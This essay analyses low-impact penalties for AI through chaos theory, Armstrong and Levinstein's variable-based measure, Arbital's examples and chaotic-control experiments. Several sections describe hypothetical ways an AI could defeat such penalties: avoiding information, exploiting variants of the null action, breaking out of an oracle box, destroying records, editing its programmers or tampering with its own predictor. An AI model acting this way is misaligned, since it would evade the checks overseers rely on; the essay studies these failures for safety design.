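Suppose an agent's action makes the fifth digit of x a 1, the null action makes it a 0, and the agent knows nothing about any other digit. The agent cares only about which cell of an 8 by 8 grid the state is in, and the first three digits of x and of y determine that cell.

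| Step | Position of the digit | Distance over exact states | Distance over the 64 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fifth in x | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | third in x | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | first in x | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | first in y | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | third in y | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | fourth in y | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 96th in y | 1 | 0 |

The distance over the cells is 0 at first, rises to 1 for six steps, and then returns to 0 and stays there. At step 8, the states that the action makes possible form eight thin horizontal stripes, with the null action's stripes between them, and every cell contains equal parts of both. A finer grid only delays the return to 0. With 1,024 cells on each side, the digit remains visible until step 14, and each further halving of the cells' width and height adds one step.

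The agent's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its belief over exact states, doesn't increase. *Trajectory versus probability density entropy* notes that this entropy stays constant under any invertible map, and describes how the baker's map instead breaks the belief into finer and finer fragments.

An agent that could see only x would see the doubling map. *Large deviations and conditioning for chaotic non-invertible deterministic maps* (2023) gives the rule by which a belief about x changes from one step to the next:

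ρₜ(x) = ½[ρₜ₋₁(x/2) + ρₜ₋₁((x + 1)/2)].

Each step stretches the left and right halves of the old distribution to full width and averages them, which flattens any smooth bump. For this agent, the difference disappears at step 5, even if it can predict the exact value of x as well as anyone could. The difference is now in y, which the agent has left out, so a reversible world looks irreversible to it.

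### What mixing does and how long it takes

The baker's map has the mixing property that Park's argument about the butterfly relied on. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, compares mixing to a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water. Eventually, every spoonful contains nearly the same share of ink, wherever the drop fell. Similarly, if the agent's beliefs start out spread over some volume of states, its predictions with and without an action approach the same number in each cell of a finite grid, so the distance between them goes to zero.

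This is compatible with a constant distance over exact states because mixing applies to one fixed region at a time. For any region you choose, the probability that the state is in it eventually becomes almost the same whether or not the agent acted. But at every moment there are thinner regions whose probabilities still differ, and the total variation distance over exact states takes all of them into account. Mackey and Tyran-Kamińska (2018), in *Deterministic Brownian Motion*, call a system "exact" if the full distance also goes to zero. One of their examples is the hat map, which resembles the doubling map but folds the second half over. No reversible map can be exact, by the argument above.

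Werndl doubts that magnifying errors makes chaos special, because many systems that aren't chaotic do it too. She proposes to define chaos as mixing, and concludes that for predicting any event, "all sufficiently past events are approximately probabilistically irrelevant". How far back those events must be depends on the event being predicted and the precision you want. Mixing alone doesn't guarantee that they become irrelevant within any particular time, and a system can mix even if errors don't grow exponentially on average. A designer who relies on mixing to keep butterfly effects out of the penalty therefore has to know how fast the chosen variables mix.

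Some systems never mix, such as a clock hand that turns by the same irrational fraction of a circle at every step. In the long run the hand spends equal time in arcs of equal length, so it is ergodic, the lowest of the five levels in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011). But an agent's belief about the hand's position rotates without spreading. If the agent knows roughly where the hand is and pushes it forward a quarter turn, its predictions with and without the push stay a quarter turn apart forever.

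### Billions of variables

An effect fades from an agent's predictions only if the agent ignores some detail or the world's laws destroy that detail. Coarse-graining means choosing which details to ignore, by treating all detailed states that agree on chosen variables as one state. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think designers would need millions or billions of these variables to constrain a superintelligent AI, with enough variety that the AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

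The AI only estimates the variables, so nobody has to measure them. A variable doesn't have to keep its meaning either. Designers could define the closing numbers as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, including in worlds where the exchange no longer exists. They have to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but they could include a whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an extremely powerful AI could still take control of the world and set every variable to the value it wanted, but they hope the penalty will stop it before it gets that far.

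Their maximum over single combinations, or cells, is tiny whenever both predictions are spread over very many cells, as the earlier example with a million combinations showed. With billions of variables, such a spread is almost inevitable.

Even 300 yes-or-no variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Suppose the AI would normally consider the variables independent and each equally likely to be yes or no, but it decides to force some of them to yes.

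| Variables that the AI forces | Largest change in one cell | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0.999 |
| 280 | 0.000001 | almost 1 |
| 300 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The AI can take over 280 of the 300 variables for a penalty of about μ/1,000,000. Adding variables can shrink the penalty further. One more coin toss that the AI doesn't affect halves the probability of every cell, and so halves R. Armstrong and Levinstein expected each additional variable to make the penalty harder to evade. A larger μ wouldn't fix the formula, because the right value would change with each added variable.

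Adding up the changes avoids the problem. Half the sum of |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)| over all cells V is the total variation distance, and including an unrelated coin toss as a variable leaves it unchanged. No new variable can reduce it, because every set of the old combinations is also a set of the new ones. The distance also stays between 0 and 1, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard way to compare two distributions, can be infinite if one rules out something the other allows.

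But the sum gets close to 1 too easily. Suppose the AI raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 50.1% for each of a million independent variables. You wouldn't notice this in any one variable, but the expected number of yeses rises by two standard deviations, and the total variation distance is 0.68. With ten million variables it is 0.998. A designer could instead compare the variables one at a time and average the changes, which would give 0.001 here, but this would miss changes in how the variables are correlated. For example, if two variables with a 50% probability of a yes start to agree every time, their individual probabilities stay the same, so the average change is zero.

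Naiff and Goel also restate the proposal as the expected size of the largest difference in any one variable. This measure doesn't shrink as the number of variables grows, but it takes the size of the difference before averaging, the order Armstrong warned against. In a chaotic world, at least one of billions of variables will almost always end up very different, so nearly every action would get a high score, however carefully the designer had chosen the variables.

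### Effects that outlast mixing

Changing where a drop of ink falls in a glass of water makes no lasting difference to any spoonful, but adding a second drop doubles the ink in all of them. Mixing removes the influence of where something started but doesn't change conserved quantities. Werndl describes mechanical systems that are chaotic only among states with the same energy. An action that adds energy to such a system moves it to states it would otherwise never have visited, and it stays among them until something takes the energy away. Other systems have stable regions next to chaotic ones, so a push from one to the other can also have a permanent effect.

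Changes that are irreversible in the everyday sense also last, even under reversible laws. The pieces of a broken vase could in principle fly back together, but only from a vanishingly small share of the states in which they could be lying on the floor. Krakovna and colleagues based an impact measure on this idea, and Naiff and Goel set out the measure's simplest form. If the agent needs N steps to reach the baseline state, the penalty is 1 − γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, the penalty for closing a door is 0.19 if returning to the baseline takes two steps, while the penalty for breaking a vase is 1 because no number of steps is enough. The penalty for burning down a city is also 1, so a later version is based on how many states the action puts out of reach, or makes harder to reach, compared with the baseline.

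Things that copy themselves can turn a small action into a permanent one. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in the online encyclopedia where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on AI alignment, illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. In its more modern example, someone tells an AI to paint all cars pink. The AI uses tiny machines that copy themselves, and they keep multiplying after they have painted the cars.

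Suppose each machine makes one copy of itself in a day with probability p and otherwise breaks down. Let q be the probability that a machine's line eventually dies out. This happens if the machine breaks, or if it makes a copy and both lines die out, so

q = (1 − p) + pq².

If p is one half or less, the line is certain to die out. If p is larger, the chance q that it dies out is (1 − p)/p. With p at 0.9, a single machine has an eight in nine chance of starting a line that never dies out, unless it runs short of materials. Even if wind makes it impossible to predict where any of the machines will be, the AI can predict that there will probably be a great many.

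Institutions last because people keep restoring them. Traffic in Stockholm on a given afternoon is about as hard to predict months ahead as the weather, but Swedes have driven on the right since September 1967, and each driver has a strong reason to keep doing what the others do. Suppose a rule like this has a 0.1% chance each year of switching to the other side, and the same chance of switching back. The gap between the predictions with and without the original change is then 0.998ᵗ after t years, which halves about every 350 years, or every 34 years if the chance is 1%. News can also have lasting effects. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere fact that an AI has done something might become widely known and influence the development of AI, economic policy and philosophy.

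### A poison whose victims nobody can name

A penalty on foreseeable effects seems to excuse anyone who harms strangers at random. Arbital gives the example of releasing poison into the environment without knowing who will get hurt, and raises the concern that such a penalty confuses what the agent knows about the world with the world itself.

Suppose a poison will kill exactly 100 people in a city of a million, and the agent has no idea which 100. Each person's risk rises by only 0.0001, so an agent that checked the residents one at a time for a large change would find none. But expected deaths rise by 100, so the agent foresees the harm if it tracks the number of deaths instead of each resident's fate.

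Counting deaths also distinguishes the poison from a sneeze. Over the years, a sneeze may change who dies in traffic accidents, and may affect more than 100 people. But the agent has no reason to expect more deaths with the sneeze than without it, because the sneeze is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. The poison slightly raises the risk of death for each of a million people, and these increases add up to 100 expected deaths.

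How well an agent's measure detects the poison also depends on how many people die of other causes. Suppose each resident independently has a 0.8% chance of dying this year anyway. The number of deaths without the poison then averages about 8,000, with a standard deviation of 89. The poison adds about 99, since one of its victims would probably have died anyway, and the total variation distance between the predicted death tolls with and without the poison is 0.42. If the agent also can't tell how bad the flu season will be, and the standard deviation is therefore 500, the distance falls to 0.08, although the expected number of extra deaths is still 99. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum, taken over complete lists of who dies, would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. If the agent also records causes of death, the distance rises to 1, because nobody would otherwise have died of this poison.

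All this only partly answers Arbital's worry. An agent that doesn't know the substance is toxic predicts no extra deaths. A measure that compares only averages also misses the risk of releasing a substance that the agent thinks is equally likely to kill 100 people or save 100, because expected deaths don't change. Most people would want to be asked before someone released it.

Counting deaths can also create a bad incentive. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills people to keep the world's yearly death toll where it would have been without the cure. Recording causes of death would expose the killings, but it would also penalise the cure. Counting only increases in deaths seems sensible, but it builds in the judgement that fewer deaths are good, and low impact was attractive because it might not need such judgements.

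### A planet slightly out of place

An impact measure that counts the wrong differences can be much worse than one that counts too few. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth. Within a billion years this will noticeably change the planets' orbits, by amounts the AI can estimate. If the AI measures impact by how much mass is moved, killing every human would count as trivial compared with the change in the orbits.

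The Earth has about 12 trillion times the mass of all the people on it. If impact is measured as mass times distance moved, shifting the planet by one millimetre counts as much as moving everyone alive by 12 million kilometres. An AI using this measure would have a reason to kill everyone if doing so helped it keep the planet on its old course.

The case probably overestimates what an AI could predict. Because the inner planets' orbits are chaotic, the AI couldn't predict where on its orbit the Earth would be in a billion years, with or without the imbalance. But the argument still holds over a thousand years. The AI might well foresee a small shift in that time, and a measure based on mass would rank that shift above everyone's death even if the penalty covered only foreseeable effects.

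Coarse-graining does better here because it counts changes in probability instead of kilograms. The Earth's position is then one variable among billions, while killing everyone would disturb the stock exchange, the electricity supply and everything else that people run. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a continuous variable needs "a sensible binning", which means dividing its range into intervals and recording only which interval it falls in. Moving the Earth by one millimetre almost never changes the recorded interval if the intervals are a thousand kilometres wide, but always does if they are a tenth of a millimetre wide. A list with millions of finely divided planetary variables and only a few about people could still rate that shift as a larger impact than killing everyone.

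Someone therefore has to decide which variables to include and how finely to divide them. Arbital calls the choice of variables "value-laden". Naiff and Goel agree that it depends on human values, but they expect it to be easier than teaching a machine all of them. They point out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact, whatever each thought of it. A variable that nobody cares about for its own sake can also stand in for others. For example, if the Moon disappeared, that would affect many things people do care about. Where people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest treating an act as high-impact if anyone would. That is safe, but it might leave the AI able to do very little, since among eight billion people someone will object to almost anything.

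## How the verdict changes when the agent knows more

Even after designers have chosen the variables, an action's score depends on how much the agent knows. In the earlier example, an action moves a hurricane from each of ten coasts to the next. The belief difference is 0 for an agent with no idea where the storm is heading. If a forecast narrows the target to coasts 1 to 5, moving the storm would change that to coasts 2 to 6. Coast 1 would lose a probability of 0.2 and coast 6 would gain it, so the belief difference is 0.2. For an agent that knows the exact coast, the belief difference is 1.

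| What the agent knows | Move it to the next coast | Send it to coast 1 (average over forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9 |
| Which half of the coasts | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Which pair of coasts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The exact coast | 1 | 0.9 |

The average for the second action is the same whether or not the agent has a forecast, because sending the storm to coast 1 never makes coast 1 less likely to be hit. Moving the storm one coast along makes any given coast more likely to be hit under some forecasts and less likely under others, and these changes cancel when an agent without a forecast averages them.

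### Why learning raises the expected difference

The same thing happens with any action and any source of information. Suppose the agent will receive a report o with probability p(o), and the report doesn't depend on what the agent then does. Let P₁ᵒ and P₀ᵒ be its predictions after the report, with and without the action, and let D(o) be the total variation distance between them. Before the report arrives, each prediction is an average of the later ones. So for any set of futures A,

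P₁(A) − P₀(A) = Σ p(o) [P₁ᵒ(A) − P₀ᵒ(A)] ≤ Σ p(o) D(o).

This holds for every A, so the belief difference before the report is at most the average belief difference after it, a property called convexity. The two are equal when the same set A has the largest change after every report, as coast 1 does above.

The same-world difference stays the same on average as the agent learns, because it is already an average over starting states. Once the agent knows the complete state and the laws and has done the calculation, each of its predictions is a single future. The belief difference is then 1 if the action changes the future and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the probability of a change. Learning therefore raises the expected belief difference towards the same-world difference, and full knowledge makes them equal.

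Learning a particular fact can still lower the belief difference. In the election with 1,000 other voters, the belief difference is 2.5% for an AI that knows how breakfast will sway the capricious voter. If the AI then learns how everyone else will vote, the belief difference falls to 0% in the 97.5% of cases where the others don't tie and rises to 100% in the 2.5% where they do, so the average stays at 2.5%. For an AI that doesn't know the voter's tastes, the belief difference starts at 0%, and learning them raises the average to 1.3%.

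In the example with 1,001 switches, only the number of switches the agent checks matters, not what it finds. The agent starts out 99% sure of the position of each of the other 1,000 switches, and flipping its own changes the probability of a hurricane by less than two parts in a billion. Each switch it checks multiplies that change by 1/0.98.

| Other switches the agent has checked | Change in the probability of a hurricane |
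|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000017 |
| 500 | 0.00004 |
| 900 | 0.13 |
| 990 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

Better general knowledge has the same effect. If the agent checks nothing, the change is 0.14 when it is 99.9% sure of each switch instead of 99%, and 0.82 when it is 99.99% sure.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI's difficulty in predicting chaotic events would help separate its accidental effects from its deliberate ones. This difficulty helps less as the AI improves, but designers want the penalty mainly for very capable AIs. Arbital describes the danger of testing a penalty on a weaker AI, which thinks its actions affect only a few things. A more capable version may realise that its actions affect almost everything, and by then it may be too clever for anyone to shut down.

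### A reason not to look

An ordinary agent never expects to lose by accepting free information, since it can ignore a fact that doesn't help. An agent with a penalty on its belief difference can also ignore the fact when choosing an action, but its penalty is still calculated from beliefs that include the fact.

Suppose flipping the switch completes a task worth 0.5, and the weight μ on the penalty is 1. An agent that has checked nothing expects a net score of almost 0.5. After checking 900 of the other switches, it expects 0.37, and after 966, slightly less than zero. If it checks all of them, flipping the switch would score −0.5, so it does nothing and scores 0. The agent would therefore give up almost all of the task's value to avoid learning how flipping the switch will affect the weather.

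The agent has an incentive to avoid looking only under certain conditions. The designers must calculate the penalty from what the agent believes when it acts, and the agent must plan far enough ahead to take future penalties into account. The action must also push the outcome in different directions in different starting states, or learning wouldn't raise the expected penalty. Finally, the information must add more to the penalty than it contributes to the task.

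Knowing more often raises the agent's score. Suppose two buttons each complete the task, for a reward of 0.5, but one of them also releases a poison and the agent doesn't know which. Pressing either button raises the probability of a release from 0 to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the net score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the agent finds out which button is safe, it presses that one and scores 0.5. The agent has a reason to learn this because the penalty already counts the possible harm, but it has a reason to stay ignorant of any harm that would be penalized only if it knew about it.

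Designers could remove the incentive by scoring the whole plan using the agent's beliefs before it checks any switches. The plan "check every switch, then flip mine" changes the probability of a hurricane by less than two parts in a billion, so the agent gets almost no penalty for checking. The plan "check every switch, then flip mine only if that prevents a hurricane" lowers the probability from about one half to zero, and its penalty is 0.5. The agent is then penalized for using its knowledge to steer the weather, but not for having that knowledge. However, an agent following the first plan may find that flipping its switch will cause a hurricane, and this scoring lets it go ahead without any further penalty, even though most people would want it to stop.

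### The sneeze that saved Florida

In the 2012 thread, Yudkowsky asked what happens when an AI does foresee a butterfly effect. His example was an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks it whether a program halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

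Christiano replied with his odd-or-even argument. As long as the oracle is even slightly unsure about many of the other events that decide the weather, the sneeze hardly changes the probability it assigns to a hurricane. The oracle doesn't know that it saved Florida, so it has no reason to destroy the state.

The commenter wedrifid objected that the sneeze does change what happens. In the story, the laws of physics lead to a hurricane without the sneeze and to no hurricane with it. The unchanged "background probability" reflects only someone's ignorance. Wedrifid is right about the worlds and Christiano is right about the oracle's predictions, so their claims don't conflict.

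They also disagreed about how much the oracle would need to know. Christiano said that one event is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid pointed out that having any information about every one of the others is enough to make some difference. Christiano answered that the difference shrinks exponentially with the number of poorly known events, so it matters only if a measure treats exactly zero as special. Wedrifid is mathematically correct, but Christiano is right about how small the difference is. An agent that has checked half the switches still moves the probability by only 0.00004.

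Wedrifid then offered an example that didn't involve weather. The question about the program is equivalent to an unproved theorem. The proof improves researchers' understanding of some piece of physics, which leads to a new technology for producing energy, and the oracle can foresee roughly how people will respond. Every likely result is far from the baseline. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because the researchers would then know that the answer is important. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable case is enough to refute the hope that uncertainty will hide every effect. His own example would have been an answer that leads a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

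This chain doesn't refute Christiano's argument about hurricanes, which covers effects whose direction depends on many things the agent doesn't know. A new source of energy changes the world in much the same direction whatever the small details are, so the two predictions differ as well as the two worlds. So wedrifid established that protection from unforeseeable butterfly effects doesn't make an oracle safe, because some of its important effects are foreseeable.

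Christiano's second safeguard limited the penalty to the hour after the question. The oracle writes its answer in a register, someone destroys the rest of the machine after thirty minutes, and nobody reads the answer until the hour is over. The penalty then covers neither the sneeze nor the new technology. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure was needed, or whether it was enough to give the oracle a goal that ends after an hour, limit its answer to a few bits and blow up the machine. Christiano answered that an oracle with such a goal might still break out during the hour and kill everyone to secure its reward, and that the penalty would discourage this. He accepted that nothing in the scheme made the answer itself safe. He also doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that still let an AI do useful tasks.

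Even an oracle that foresees the whole sequence of events might not attack Florida. Suppose its answer is worth 0.5, μ is 1, and it is certain about the hurricane. Answering and leaving Florida intact then scores −0.5, while silence scores 0. Answering and faking a hurricane beats silence only if the fake adds a penalty of less than 0.5, which is unlikely if the variables record anything about how Florida was destroyed. The oracle would probably say nothing and let the hurricane come. This is less dramatic than an attack but still terrible, and the penalty leads to it because the oracle knows enough to save people.

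Another participant partly answered Wedrifid's point about silence by measuring impact against a baseline world in which a random event has blanked the oracle's output. People who see a blank can't tell whether chance or the oracle produced it, so they react the same way in both cases, and the oracle's choice of silence adds no impact.

### Steering a chaotic system

An agent that foresees the effects of small actions can also use them. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this on Lorenz's 1963 equations. The system's state circles in one of two regions, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. The goal was to keep it in one wing for 8,000 time steps, or about 106 circuits, using only small nudges.

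The controller couldn't observe the true state directly. Every eight steps it received measurements with a typical error of 1.4, and it combined them with three parallel simulations to estimate the state to within about 0.32. It then ran the three simulations forward. If any of them crossed to the other wing, the controller nudged the real system at each of the next seven steps. It used the difference between a simulation that crossed and one that didn't to set the direction of the nudge.

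With forecasts four circuits long, these were the shares of 40 runs in which the system stayed in its wing:

| Size of each nudge | Controller measures all three variables | Controller measures only one (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 90% |

For comparison, the uncontrolled state moves about 0.96 in a single step. Nudges in random directions didn't work, and forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits rarely did, so the controller needs to know something about where the system is heading. Measuring only one variable made its estimate of the state nearly three times worse, but reduced its success only with the smallest nudge. In this small system, knowledge beyond a certain point didn't improve control.

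The successful nudges of 0.03 are about a tenth of the controller's uncertainty. A single nudge of that size has no foreseeable large effect, according to the formula for the window of foreseeable influence. The method works because the controller keeps measuring and correcting, so no single nudge needs to have a large effect.

This creates a problem for a penalty that scores one action at a time. Suppose the controller's error in the direction of the nudge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.32. A nudge of 0.03 then shifts its belief by a distance of 0.04, and under deterministic laws this distance can't grow. But the whole plan raises the probability of staying in one wing throughout from almost zero to 97.5%. A designer who ignores individual changes below 0.05 would miss the plan's effect entirely, so the penalty has to cover plans as well as single steps.

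Larger models are harder to steer. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, 2023) extended the method to 40 variables, with the controller making small nudges whenever it forecast an extreme event. Here, fewer observations did make control less effective. Mitsui (2025) reports that success falls to about 60%, at least in one setting, when the controller can nudge only a single site. Mitsui proposes updating the local nudges as the forecast changes. RIKEN (2026), the Japanese research institute where much of this work began, describes Takemasa Miyoshi's general principle linking the estimation of a chaotic system's state to its control. Forecasters adjust a simulation to bring it closer to the real atmosphere, and a controller would adjust the real atmosphere to bring it closer to a simulation in which, for example, a typhoon does no damage.

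In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) used a realistic weather model instead of these toy equations. Their controller ran 100 simulations of an idealised tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, it made a new one-hour forecast and then removed a little water vapour from the air just above the sea, choosing new places each time. The most effective places were about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. The team tested six settings that differed in how few places the controller could change, and the cyclone weakened in all but the most restrictive.

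The area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of weakening storms by cooling the ocean estimated that about 100,000 would be needed. But the nudges weren't tiny, as they removed about half a gram of water per kilogram of air, which corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Sawada and colleagues used one simulated storm, did not measure how often the method succeeds, and say they have not shown that cyclones are controllable. In the real world, an American project seeded tropical cyclones with silver iodide between 1962 and 1981 without confirming a robust effect.

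Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, explains why nobody should expect to steer the whole atmosphere. Keeping a simulation close to the real weather requires large corrections all over the globe, which are easy to make in a computer and impossible in the sky. A realistic controller can act only within a small region, and disturbances keep arriving from outside. Let γ be the rate at which the controller shrinks the gap between actual and desired weather inside its region, λ the rate at which the gap grows outside, and b the strength with which the outside affects the inside. If the gap starts at e₁ inside and e₀ outside, control lasts for about

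T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)e₁ / (b e₀)].

As with the prediction horizon, the time grows only logarithmically with improvements, so multiplying γ + λ by ten adds just 2.3/λ. If gaps outside the region double once a day, that is about three days. Sawada tested the idea on a simulated chaotic surface with 100 pairs of actual and desired histories. Strong enough controls across the whole surface closed the gap between the histories, while the same controls in the target region alone held it down only briefly. Success varied greatly between pairs, even with identical controls, and was greater when the desired history differed from the natural one mainly inside the region. All this evidence comes from simulations, and it supports the claim that an agent with good forecasts can use small, repeated actions to get large, chosen effects, but so far only in small systems or over limited areas and times.

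### How skilled players avoid chaos

Pinball shows how an agent can greatly influence a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Instead of planning a long series of bounces, skilled players catch the ball with a flipper, hold it, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. In the argument about chaos and intelligence, some people take this as evidence that chaos forces a player to avoid most of the board, while their critics conclude that chaos puts no useful limit on the score, since the best players can reportedly keep a ball in play until they are too tired to go on.

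The critics have the better case about scores, because fast corrections can make up for poor forecasts. Between round bumpers with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by about five. To predict 12 bounces to within 2.4 centimetres, a player needs to know the starting position to within an atom's width. A player who could correct the ball after every bounce would need to know its position only to within about 5 millimetres each time. In general, if errors grow at rate L and the agent corrects them every τ seconds, its error at each correction must be below exp(−Lτ) times the largest error it can tolerate, however long the game lasts. But the agent can make these corrections only if it has a flipper in the right place, and an AI that gives one answer and then shuts down has no equivalent.

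An agent that gets its way by keeping to the predictable parts of the world can't easily avoid a penalty on its belief difference. If a plan raises the agent's probability of some result from q to p, its predictions with and without the plan differ by at least p − q, provided the chosen variables include that result. The strongest argument for measuring impact through the agent's own predictions is that an agent can't knowingly steer the world towards a result without expecting that result to become more likely.

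### When everything is already disturbed

A measure that counts every butterfly effect creates an incentive that Arbital calls chaotic permissiveness. If any action will rearrange the atmosphere, the agent incurs the penalty for that whatever it does, so it may as well choose the arrangement. Arbital's example is an AI that destroys a target with lightning.

Suppose an agent's ordinary work disturbs the air and sends the hurricane to a random coast. There is a 0.9 probability that this coast differs from the one the storm would otherwise have hit. The probability is the same if the agent deliberately sends the storm to coast 1, so a penalty on the same-world difference gives the agent no reason not to aim the storm. The belief difference, by contrast, is 0 for the accidental disturbance and 0.9 for the deliberate one, which is what the designers want.

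The belief difference distinguishes accidentally moving the storm from deliberately steering it only while the agent can't predict where an accidental disturbance will send it. As the agent's knowledge grows, the measure becomes permissive again. If the agent knows that its work will move the storm from coast 4 to coast 7, the belief difference is 1, the same as if it deliberately steered the storm to coast 1.

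A well-informed agent can also look for a way of doing its work that happens to leave the storm on its original course. If each variation in its work sends the storm to a random coast, about one variation in ten will leave it on course. With ten independent storms, only about one in ten billion will do so for all of them, and with billions of chaotic variables the search is hopeless.

An agent's impact can be hard to judge even when it does nothing. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that if every action except the null action carries a huge penalty, the agent will always take the null action, but in a form that suits its goals. A computer that outputs nothing still emits radiation from its circuits and refreshes its display, and the timing of the refresh can vary. If the designers count all these variations as the null action, the agent can choose among them without penalty.

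### Holding the world to its course

Some penalties give an agent an incentive to prevent change. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that spreads across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state the AI would have expected after the null action. In another Arbital example, an AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it.

Whether the agent has this incentive depends on the measure. Suppose the agent forecasts next month's temperature in some city as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If the penalty is the expected squared distance from the forecast's average, it is 25 when the agent leaves the weather alone and 0 when it holds the temperature exactly at the average, so the agent gains by taking control. If the penalty is the belief difference, calculated over one-degree intervals, it is 0 when the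 agent leaves the weather alone and 0.92 when it holds the temperature at the average, because the forecast gave the middle interval a probability of only 0.08. Under this measure, making the world more predictable counts as a large impact.

The incentive comes back for an agent that knows exactly what the weather would have been. Its baseline is then a single course, any disturbance scores 1, and forcing the world back onto that course scores 0. Arbital describes a version with two tasks. While painting cars in the first, the AI quietly builds a weather-control system. The system can't undo the disturbance the AI has already caused, but it prevents the AI's work on the second task from disturbing the weather again.

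Sawada's results suggest that such a weather-control system is far beyond present engineering, because it would have to suppress disturbances everywhere at once, but they don't rule it out for an AI with machines all over the planet. A penalty that covers both tasks together would be large if the agent built the system. But Arbital points out that an agent that cares about its impact across tasks may also try to influence which tasks its programmers give it.

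### Whose beliefs should count?

A measure that uses only the agent's current beliefs can't leave out unforeseeable effects without rewarding ignorance. Suppose that learning leaves the penalty for a fixed action unchanged on average. This must hold even when the agent learns the complete starting state, so today's penalty is the average, over all possible starting states, of the penalty for an agent that knows the state. If a fully informed agent's penalty is 1 when the action changes the future and 0 when it doesn't, that average is the same-world difference, which counts every redirected hurricane. A penalty that leaves those hurricanes out must therefore rise on average with some kinds of learning.

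Designers can avoid this by measuring impact with beliefs other than the agent's. They could use a fixed predictor that doesn't learn when the agent does, such as a copy of the agent's forecasting system from before it started work. The agent then gains nothing by staying ignorant, but it may know things that aren't in the predictor. Suppose the agent has checked all 1,000 other switches, while the predictor assigns only 99% probability to the actual position of each. If the agent wants a hurricane, it can flip its switch exactly when that will cause one. Given only the flip, the predictor's probability of a hurricane changes by less than two parts in a billion.

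A weak predictor can do better if the designers give it the agent's whole plan. It still can't tell whether the agent will flip the switch, but it can work out that there will be a hurricane either way, so the probability it assigns to a hurricane rises from about one half to 1. Similarly, a spectator who can't guess a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will win. But the predictor must understand what the agent knows and wants, which is hard for a weaker system.

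Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on detectable effects goes in the other direction, because it uses the AI's estimate of what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would predict. The ideal reasoner starts from the background information available before anyone turned the AI on, and it can't see facts that nobody has recorded. If the switch positions follow from known facts through a very long calculation, the ideal reasoner knows them all, and an AI that hasn't done the calculation must still expect a penalty of about 1 for flipping its switch. If nobody has recorded the positions and no known facts imply them, the ideal reasoner knows no more about them than the AI does.

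This gives the AI no reason to avoid thinking, because it can't expect further calculation to raise or lower its estimate as long as its guesses about the ideal reasoner are consistent. It also has no reason to avoid making observations, because the background information stays fixed. However, the penalty includes butterfly effects that someone with enough computing power could have traced from the known facts.

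Detection also depends on what a later judge can see. Suppose a judge initially thinks it equally likely that the agent flipped its switch and that it didn't. The best possible judge is right with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the predictions of the evidence with and without the flip. A judge who sees only whether there was a hurricane does hardly better than chance, while one who also has a record of the other 1,000 switches is always right. If the designers give the judge only some of the evidence, an AI can improve its score by destroying records as well as by doing little.

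### An agent that changes its own predictor

An AI can also tamper with a penalty that it calculates for itself. If it alters its predictor to give every event a probability of one half, whatever the AI does, the belief difference for every action becomes zero. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully convinced by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were committed to it too. They warn especially against defining the predictor as whatever comes out of a certain box, since the AI can physically change the box. Even if the predictor is safe, the AI might change the process that prepares the predictor's inputs.

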